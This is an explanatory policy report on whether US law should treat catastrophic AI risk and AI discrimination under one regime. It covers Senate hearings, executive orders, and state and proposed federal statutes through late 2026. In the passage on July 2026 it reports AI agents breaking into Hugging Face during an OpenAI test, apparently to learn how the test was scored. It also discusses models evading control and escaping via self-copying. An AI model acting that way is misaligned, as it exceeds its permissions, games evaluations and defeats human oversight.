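# Catastrophic AI Risk and Civil-Rights Harms in US Policy: One Regulatory Scope or Two

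## The two kinds of AI risk and who in the United States can regulate them

American officials worry about artificial intelligence (AI) for two reasons. Very capable AI systems could one day kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Ordinary AI systems already help decide who gets a job or a mortgage, sometimes in ways that break anti-discrimination law. In a London speech in November 2023, then Vice President Kamala Harris included both in the "full spectrum of AI risk". People who accept that grouping still disagree about whether a single body of law should cover both.

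### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses its prospects or its control over its own future. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) sorts risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing". Existential risks are the crushing ones that affect nearly everyone who would ever have lived. Besides extinction, they include civilization stagnating permanently or getting stuck in a dismal state it cannot undo.

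The usual example of catastrophic AI risk is a system far more capable than its makers that pursues a goal nobody intended and that nobody can switch off. *Weighing the Risks*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the subject, who expects that without proper precautions "literally everyone on Earth will die". The case for worrying rests on argument because no such catastrophe has happened.

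A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, sudden harm short of extinction. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives two examples that legislators in three states had in mind that year: an AI model that helps a nonexpert develop a weapon of mass destruction, and one that helps someone carry out a large-scale cyberattack. AI laws usually define the threshold for catastrophic harm by a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage.

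Civil-rights harm is discrimination or the denial of another legally protected right. In 2022, for example, the Justice Department settled a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits to determine which users saw housing advertisements. The case involved no deaths, and most of the people affected could not have known about it because users can't tell which advertisements they were not shown.

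People often confuse "existential" and "catastrophic" risks, partly because the same chain of events can lead to either. An engineered virus could kill ten million people, which would be catastrophic, or everyone, which would be existential, and a regulator looking at the laboratory beforehand may be unable to tell which. Usage is also loose. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, collects cases in which writers treat the two words as interchangeable or write "existential" when they mean only extinction.

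Congress has done little to clarify these terms. A 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's meaning, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would seriously set back civilization worldwide. The law also defines a joint term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", so broadly that the destruction of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Greaves (2023) surveys the candidates in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* because she thinks it is still not completely clear what the notion means.

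The distinction matters because an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, applies to only one of the two. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only extinction would prevent everything that would have come afterwards.

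Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives (10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>). Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to rank extinction above both discrimination and ordinary catastrophes. Others may reject it because the probabilities look like guesswork or because people who don't yet exist seem to have a weaker claim, but they can still want rules against AI-assisted weapons because weapons kill people.

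### The two camps

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm that AI companies were already doing. Journalists have since often described the dispute as a quarrel between the AI safety community, which studies how to keep advanced systems under control, and the AI ethics community, which studies bias, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use. In Washington the ethics community overlaps with civil-rights lawyers and advocacy groups.

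Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split between the two fields. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each one as safety, ethics or mixed by counting keywords, and examined who wrote papers together. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two communities. When they randomly relabelled the authors, the clustering was almost never that strong.

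However, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the study with at least two papers counted as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. That figure probably overstates the overlap, since one keyword from the other side's list was enough to make an author mixed. The study also covered only conference authors, who are not the people who write laws, and did not include civil-rights lawyers or Senate staff.

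Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the division into an ethics camp and a safety camp a caricature. In it, the ethics camp cares about inequality, sees its causes as social and thinks the industry exaggerates what AI can do, while the safety camp cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the industry's claims. The paper accepts that some of this is real. Safety researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build an AI that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the quarrel over urgency and money follows from this disagreement. Safety researchers also lean towards benefiting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers lean towards helping those who already carry the heaviest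 burdens.

But the two groups overlap considerably. Members of both doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, want binding rules, often support the same proposals, and fear that flaws in today's designs will be hard to reverse later. Many people belong to neither group, including security professionals, open-source developers and libertarians. Bristow and colleagues point out that the labels are also misleading. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety issue for the person it harms, and a duty to future generations is as much an ethical position as a duty to the poor. The term "existential" is ambiguous too, because ethics researchers also use it for threats to the survival of a particular person or community.

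### Three separate questions

The caricature persists partly because it reduces three questions to a choice of sides: whether both kinds of harm matter, whether attention to one comes at the expense of the other, and whether one regulatory regime (a set of rules, the body that enforces them, the firms they bind and the penalties they carry) should cover both. Answering any one of these leaves the others largely open.

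It is consistent to hold that both harms matter and that one regime should not cover them. The argument in Just Security is that bias, fake media and uncontrollable AI are all genuine problems, but that different people should handle them. On this view, bias and privacy are policy problems that governments can tackle with familiar regulations and standards, while preventing loss of control depends more on research inside the companies, supported by public funding and some controls on models. Fu and Phillips-Robins instead divide the work by level of government. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of large AI models, which is a national industry with national-security risks, and that states are well placed to govern many uses, such as software that evaluates mortgage applications. Bristow and colleagues suggest that a government could assign different concerns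 to different departments.

Whether the two concerns compete does not settle whether they should fall under one regulatory regime or two. Someone who thinks they compete might want two regimes, so that work on one concern does not take attention and resources from the other. The same person might instead want one regime, so that legislators cannot quietly drop discrimination in a year when the news is mostly about extinction.

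The term "one regime" is also ambiguous. Congress could pass a single statute with a chapter on weapons and a chapter on hiring, and assign each chapter to a different agency. Whether that counts as one regime or two depends on whether one counts statutes or enforcing agencies.

### Who can act

Congress has the widest power. It can create new duties for companies nationwide, fund an agency to enforce them and override the states, but it has used little of that power on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that gave anyone broad authority over the development or use of AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills. In September 2026 some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress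 passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 is more eager to regulate, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that its bills will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

The president can act without Congress by executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies on how to use the powers they have. An order cannot give agencies powers that Congress never granted, and it does not by itself invalidate a state statute. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore led the Justice Department to set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the landscape and limitations of the federal push* (2026) warns that the administration's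 legal theories may meet significant obstacles there. Presidents also hold some emergency powers that Congress granted long ago. Axios' *How agencies can regulate AI without new powers* (2024) lists two that could reach AI: the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

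Existing statutes give federal agencies much more power over civil-rights harms than over catastrophic risk. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces laws against job discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other traits, and those laws apply whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. The AI Now Institute recounts that the commission issued guidance on discrimination by hiring software in May 2023, without waiting for any AI law. The 2022 statute on global catastrophic risk requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment and report to Congress every ten years, but it places no requirements on companies.

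States have the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws in 41 states in 2024, most of them narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who did not consent. State attorneys general can also sue under older laws. After the November 2026 elections, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

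Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out its forms. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states in a statute from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption implied, either because federal rules fill a whole field, as they do for nuclear safety, or because a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress can protect chosen state laws with a savings clause. When it overrides state laws, it has normally replaced them with a federal rule. A 2025 proposal to halt state AI regulation for ten years included no such replacement, and the Senate removed it that July.

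### Rules before release and liability after harm

Lawmakers choose when a rule applies as well as who enforces it. A nuclear plant needs a federal license before it runs. Under liability law, a firm can sell its product without prior approval but pays damages if a court later finds that the product did unlawful harm.

Discrimination law has mostly relied on liability. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that courts typically act after the discrimination has happened, and that the employer or landlord pays, while the company that supplied the software is harder to sue. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, instead placed duties on developers before anyone had used their systems. It required developers of systems for "consequential" decisions, such as those on housing and jobs, to document their products and assess them for bias. A 2025 New York bill applied the same early approach to catastrophic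 risk and would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Congress may combine the two methods. The Senate draft described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, pairs a power to block models with a duty of care, the kind of obligation on which courts commonly base liability.

Liability does not work for the most extreme catastrophes, because it requires a surviving plaintiff, a working court and a defendant who can pay. Checks before release are less effective against discrimination, because a hiring program may pass all of the developer's tests and still screen out older applicants when a particular employer runs it on its own records.

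## How US officials have described AI's danger to humanity since 2023

American officials have described AI's danger to humanity in four main ways, and each has tended to go with a different policy. Officials who warn of extinction usually want to slow or stop the most advanced work. Those who warn of mass-casualty misuse, in which somebody uses AI to build a biological or nuclear weapon or launch a huge cyberattack, want the government to test models before companies release them. Those who warn of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it, tend to propose shutdown mechanisms. Officials who focus mainly on national-security competition worry that China will get the best AI first, and usually want American companies to go faster. Many officials have used more than one of these descriptions.

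### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticizes the AI industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that senators spent much of their time on elections, copyright, jobs and privacy. When they turned to larger dangers, they often had different ones in mind.

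Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, read Altman one of his own old statements, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman responded about jobs, but Marcus objected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. Nobody in the exchange mentioned extinction, although the statement Blumenthal read was clearly about it.

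Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us", and to say what rules they would make. He also asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating it. Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before wide release, and an agency with the power to recall products. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable models, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Those tests would check for loss of control rather than the misuse Kennedy had described.

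Two Republicans compared AI to nuclear technology. Josh Hawley of Missouri asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared it to nuclear power stations, and wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools as is done for those stations. Altman and Marcus agreed with him, while Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators and to write rules for the riskiest uses. Graham also warned that no international arrangement would work unless it dealt with China. He was treating China as a reason to extend controls in 2023, but within two years the White House was treating it as a reason to reduce them.

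### From the extinction statement to bills on extreme risks

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of two rival companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose research helped make modern AI possible. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of the few American officeholders who signed.

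The statement specified how high a priority governments should give the problem but recommended no policies. Signers did not commit to a pause, licensing or testing. That probably helped attract so many signatures, and it also let legislators cite the statement in support of almost any AI bill.

Senator Richard Blumenthal held another hearing in July. In opening remarks published by his office, he said the future was not "science fiction or fantasy" but "here and now". Amodei testified that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. Unlike earlier talk of extinction, his warning was about people using AI to cause harm, and it included a rough date.

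Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private meetings on AI with executives, researchers and advocates between September and December 2023, which he called AI Insight Forums. One of the last was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues released a policy roadmap that drew on the forums. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) summarizes its priorities as more AI innovation, stronger national security, and protection against AI's effects on workers and cybersecurity. The senators urged Congress to gradually raise spending on nonmilitary AI research to $32 billion a year and left Senate committees to write safety rules.

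Four other senators had by then proposed a much narrower approach. In April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine published a framework for what they called extreme risks, meaning AI that helps somebody make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would have required a government check before release, but only for models that took enormous computing power to train. It had no rules on hiring, lending or policing. That December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill was about weapons, but its sponsors evidently thought it would win more support as a way of staying ahead of other countries. It expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

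### The change of emphasis in 2025

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Vice President JD Vance explained the new position at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The danger he described came from authoritarian governments, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military power. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

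Vance has also considered the larger risks. Three months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. On this reasoning, even a real danger may not justify slowing down, because a country that slows down is left exposed to one that doesn't.

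In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had set up the institute within the Commerce Department to test advanced models. Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he told the center to keep testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These largely matched the list Romney's group had drawn up the year before, and officials still worried about mass-casualty misuse after the change of president and party.

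The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, also called for testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and it recommended research on making AI systems easier to control. David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, was more dismissive of the extreme scenarios. Fortune (2025) reported that he rejected the "doomer" narrative and expected the gains to be spread across many specialized applications rather than captured by a single superintelligence. He also doubted that AI would make people obsolete overnight.

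Some members of Congress diverged from the White House. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to submit advanced AI systems to the Energy Department, whose staff would have tested them for dangers including loss of control.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model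 Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in the online law and national security journal Lawfare, treats the combination as a licensing system in practice.

Export controls restrict what companies may send or make available to foreigners. Congress wrote them to serve national security and foreign policy, so officials can use them without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. The episode still fits awkwardly with Vance's speech, because an administration that had promised not to hold the industry back kept two of the industry's leading products off the market for nearly three weeks. The result was close to what Graham had asked for in 2023, a government able to take an AI tool out of use, but it relied on a trade law and involved no new agency.

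Outsiders cannot tell which dangers the government now tests for. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalized the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. Secrecy might make sense for a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, since the questions themselves could be dangerous, but it is harder to see why the government would need to hide the list of risks.

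### Congress after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Loss of control was mostly a theoretical worry until July 2026. That month, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Nobody died. The incident is good evidence that a company can temporarily lose control of its systems, but much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control permanently.

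On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced his resignation and warned that AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

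Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their proposals had little in common:

- Lieu promoted a bill, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, to make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could shut it down.
- Moran himself asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that "we need AI to flourish".
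- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI and the country's future.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, an idea Lieu had also raised privately with House Democratic leaders.
- Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce legislation with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

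Only Sanders's plan would stop the work that Coxon was warning about. A kill switch would let companies keep building powerful systems, and it would have to work when somebody needed it. Members could serve on a select committee without taking a position on the danger, which may be why Solender's sources thought the committee had a decent chance. Some lawmakers still disliked the idea because a new panel might take work away from existing committees.

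One Democratic ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, was not alarmed. The lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, saying it would save other members' staff from learning the subject. Solender did not name the speaker, so nobody can check the remark against a voting record. Ranking members often become chairs when their party wins a majority, so this skeptic may be running a House committee in 2027.

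Republican leaders gave no sign of sharing the urgency. With four House working days left before the election, Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a data center bill. When asked on September 10 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, Trump answered, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing to China and put the American lead at about a year (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He had sounded less certain in a 2024 podcast interview, where he mentioned people who say AI "takes over the human race" but didn't quite agree or disagree with them.

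Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, took the opposite side. On September 13 he said in an interview that Congress should help to "slow down the pace of development" so that AI could proceed safely (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). At the end of the month he called Trump's rejection of federal guardrails the "height of irresponsibility" (Prior, *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*, 2026).

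Before Trump met President Xi Jinping on September 24, seventeen senators urged him to negotiate common standards for testing frontier models and for "enforcing human control over the use of autonomous systems", with technical ways to check that both countries complied. Their letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, cites recent safety incidents and threats to infrastructure. The passages that the committee released do not mention extinction. If the main objection to slowing down is that China would not, an agreement that each side can verify is the obvious answer, provided that someone can build the tools to verify it. After the summit, analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that AI was a shared risk for both countries but that competition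 still loomed.

### The White House and the incoming Congress

Five days after the summit, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The testing center changed its name again as a result, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. The new term is likely to confuse the debate, since Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and the White House now uses nearly the same word for all AI.

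Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, attributes the administration's attitude to treating technological leadership as a matter of national security, which lets officials oppose any slowdown as dangerous in itself. That fits what Vance and Trump have said, but it fits less well with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models or the administration's latest step. On December 3, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and of the AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has also noted Trump's support for an AI kill switch.

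In the November 3 midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Within days they were planning many bills on AI systems and data centers, a sharp change from a Republican Congress that had mostly promoted the industry, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) links their plans to this year's unauthorized cyberattacks by AI systems and to the fear that AI could one day escape human control altogether.

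AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, published a plan in November that would require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. As Giella describes it, the plan would also prohibit recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better versions of themselves) that could let AI agents evade kill switches and other human controls. Schumer's office promised "comprehensive legislation" that would address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping America at the forefront of innovation, but his spokesperson did not mention loss of control. Neither plan mentions discrimination in Giella's account.

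Sanders has gone further and called AI a national emergency that demands "immediate and bold action". His declaration has no legal force, because only a president can declare an emergency that unlocks special powers. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has returned to the nuclear comparison and wants a joint House-Senate committee modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Moran is starting the bipartisan caucus with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer to find measures between doing nothing and banning AI. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican from Kentucky, expects little from any of these efforts. He argues that technology executives pay for politicians' campaigns and then write the rules for their own industry.

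### Whether "existential" means extinction

Officials who call a danger existential do not always mean that everyone might die. In her November 2023 speech, Harris extended the word to threats to the lives of particular people. Blumenthal thought of unemployment when he heard a sentence about humanity's continued existence. Lieu is the clearest example of an official who did mean human extinction, since he signed a statement that mentions "extinction", yet the bill he has promoted most since September is about shutting systems down. Most of the lawmakers who commented that autumn referred to "safety", "guardrails" or "serious risks", which they could do without having decided how bad the worst outcome would be.

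Misuse is the most common case in which an AI risk is catastrophic but not existential. The weapons listed by Romney's group could kill millions of people, but humanity would very probably recover, so the catastrophe would not be existential in Bostrom's sense. The same is true of most attacks that the renamed testing center looks for. Trump can therefore say without contradiction that he is not concerned about extinction while his own officials check whether models could help people misuse pathogens.

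Loss of control is harder to classify because it could be existential even if many people survived. Paul Christiano, whom the Biden administration had appointed head of AI safety at the US institute, warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The headline's word "extinction" goes beyond the part of the warning that Semafor quotes, which refers to most people rather than everyone. But an irreversible loss of control would be existential in Bostrom's sense even without extinction.

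These differences affect what a law would have to do. A senator worried only about bioweapons could reasonably let a company release a model that gave biologists no useful help in a series of tests. Someone who feared loss of control would want to know more, because a system with no knowledge of viruses might still resist being switched off.

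## What the law counts as a catastrophe and what it counts as discrimination

California and New York have defined AI catastrophe in law, with a threshold far below the extinction some officials have warned about. Congress passed the main discrimination statutes in the 1960s and 1970s, before employers used software to choose staff, and has never revised them for AI. An AI system can do great harm without meeting either set of definitions.

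### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the act, contains the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

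- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

One airliner crash can kill several times as many people as SB 53's threshold requires. The law has only one tier, so a model that might kill 51 people and a model that might kill everyone fall into the same category, and their developers must file the same paperwork. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument that extinction is far worse than any other disaster would probably want a higher tier with stricter duties.

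The words "materially contribute" allow the definition to cover misuse, such as a terrorist releasing a virus with a model's help, as long as that help made a real difference. The act excludes information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a public textbook. But the other source cannot be another general-purpose AI model, so a company can't excuse itself by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

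SB 53 leaves open how probable a risk has to be. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, twenty times the threshold, although by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Developers first judge whether a 0.1 percent chance is "material", and if the state sued, a court would judge it too.

The single-incident condition excludes harm spread across separate events. If a model carried out ten unrelated cyberattacks that each destroyed $200 million of property, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. Harm from discrimination usually builds up through thousands of small decisions, so it would not reach the threshold either, however large the total.

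SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. It does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, so a company that honestly describes a high risk and follows its own framework has complied.

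Only the state attorney general can sue for the act's fines, and the penalty clause names only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid a serious incident would break the act but would not face those fines.

New York began with a stricter bill. Legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 to bar the release of unreasonably risky models. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* puts the bill's threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

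The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier version and adopts California's definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm". The amendment also removed the ban on release. It cut the casualty threshold by about half, which widens the category, but made the accompanying duties lighter.

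### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill with the same two figures. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying the bill represents its Advanced AI Framework. In that framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's. The bill differs from the state laws mainly in what happens after someone finds a risk.

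| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Company proposal, October 2026 |
| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Standard of risk | Foreseeable and material | Same | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Single incident | Yes | Yes | Press accounts mention no such condition |
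| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same | Biological |
| Other pathways | Unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same | Cyberattack; evading control |
| Developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | June framework: more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |
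| Reporting deadline | 15 days after discovering an incident; 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 72 hours after an evaluator completes an assessment that finds an imminent risk |
| Strongest sanction | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Court order suspending release or use |

The information on New York's fines comes from a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that private citizens cannot sue under it.

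Under the draft described in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their most advanced models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

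The change from "material" to "imminent" is the most important difference. Under the state laws a risk leads to disclosure, while under the draft it could take a product off the market, so a higher standard of proof is reasonable. But imminence is easier to show for a planned cyberattack, which has a date, than for a model that would evade control under the right circumstances. Such a model may give no warning, so an evaluator who found that tendency could struggle to show that disaster was close. The reporting deadline adds to the problem because it runs from the end of the assessment. An evaluator who noticed a threat on the first day of a two-month review would have no duty to report it until the review was over.

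The draft would limit the government as well as empower it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), officials could block a model "only if" it met the threshold. Other federal agencies could not suspend models under the bill's framework. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June without going to a judge. Critics quoted by Tech Times UK object that the plan lets technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. That is a little unfair, since two states had already adopted the threshold, though neither uses it to decide when a model may stay on sale.

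None of the three texts includes discrimination among its pathways. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals address bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and RAISE is unusual in leaving them out. Anthropic would leave such issues to other laws, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

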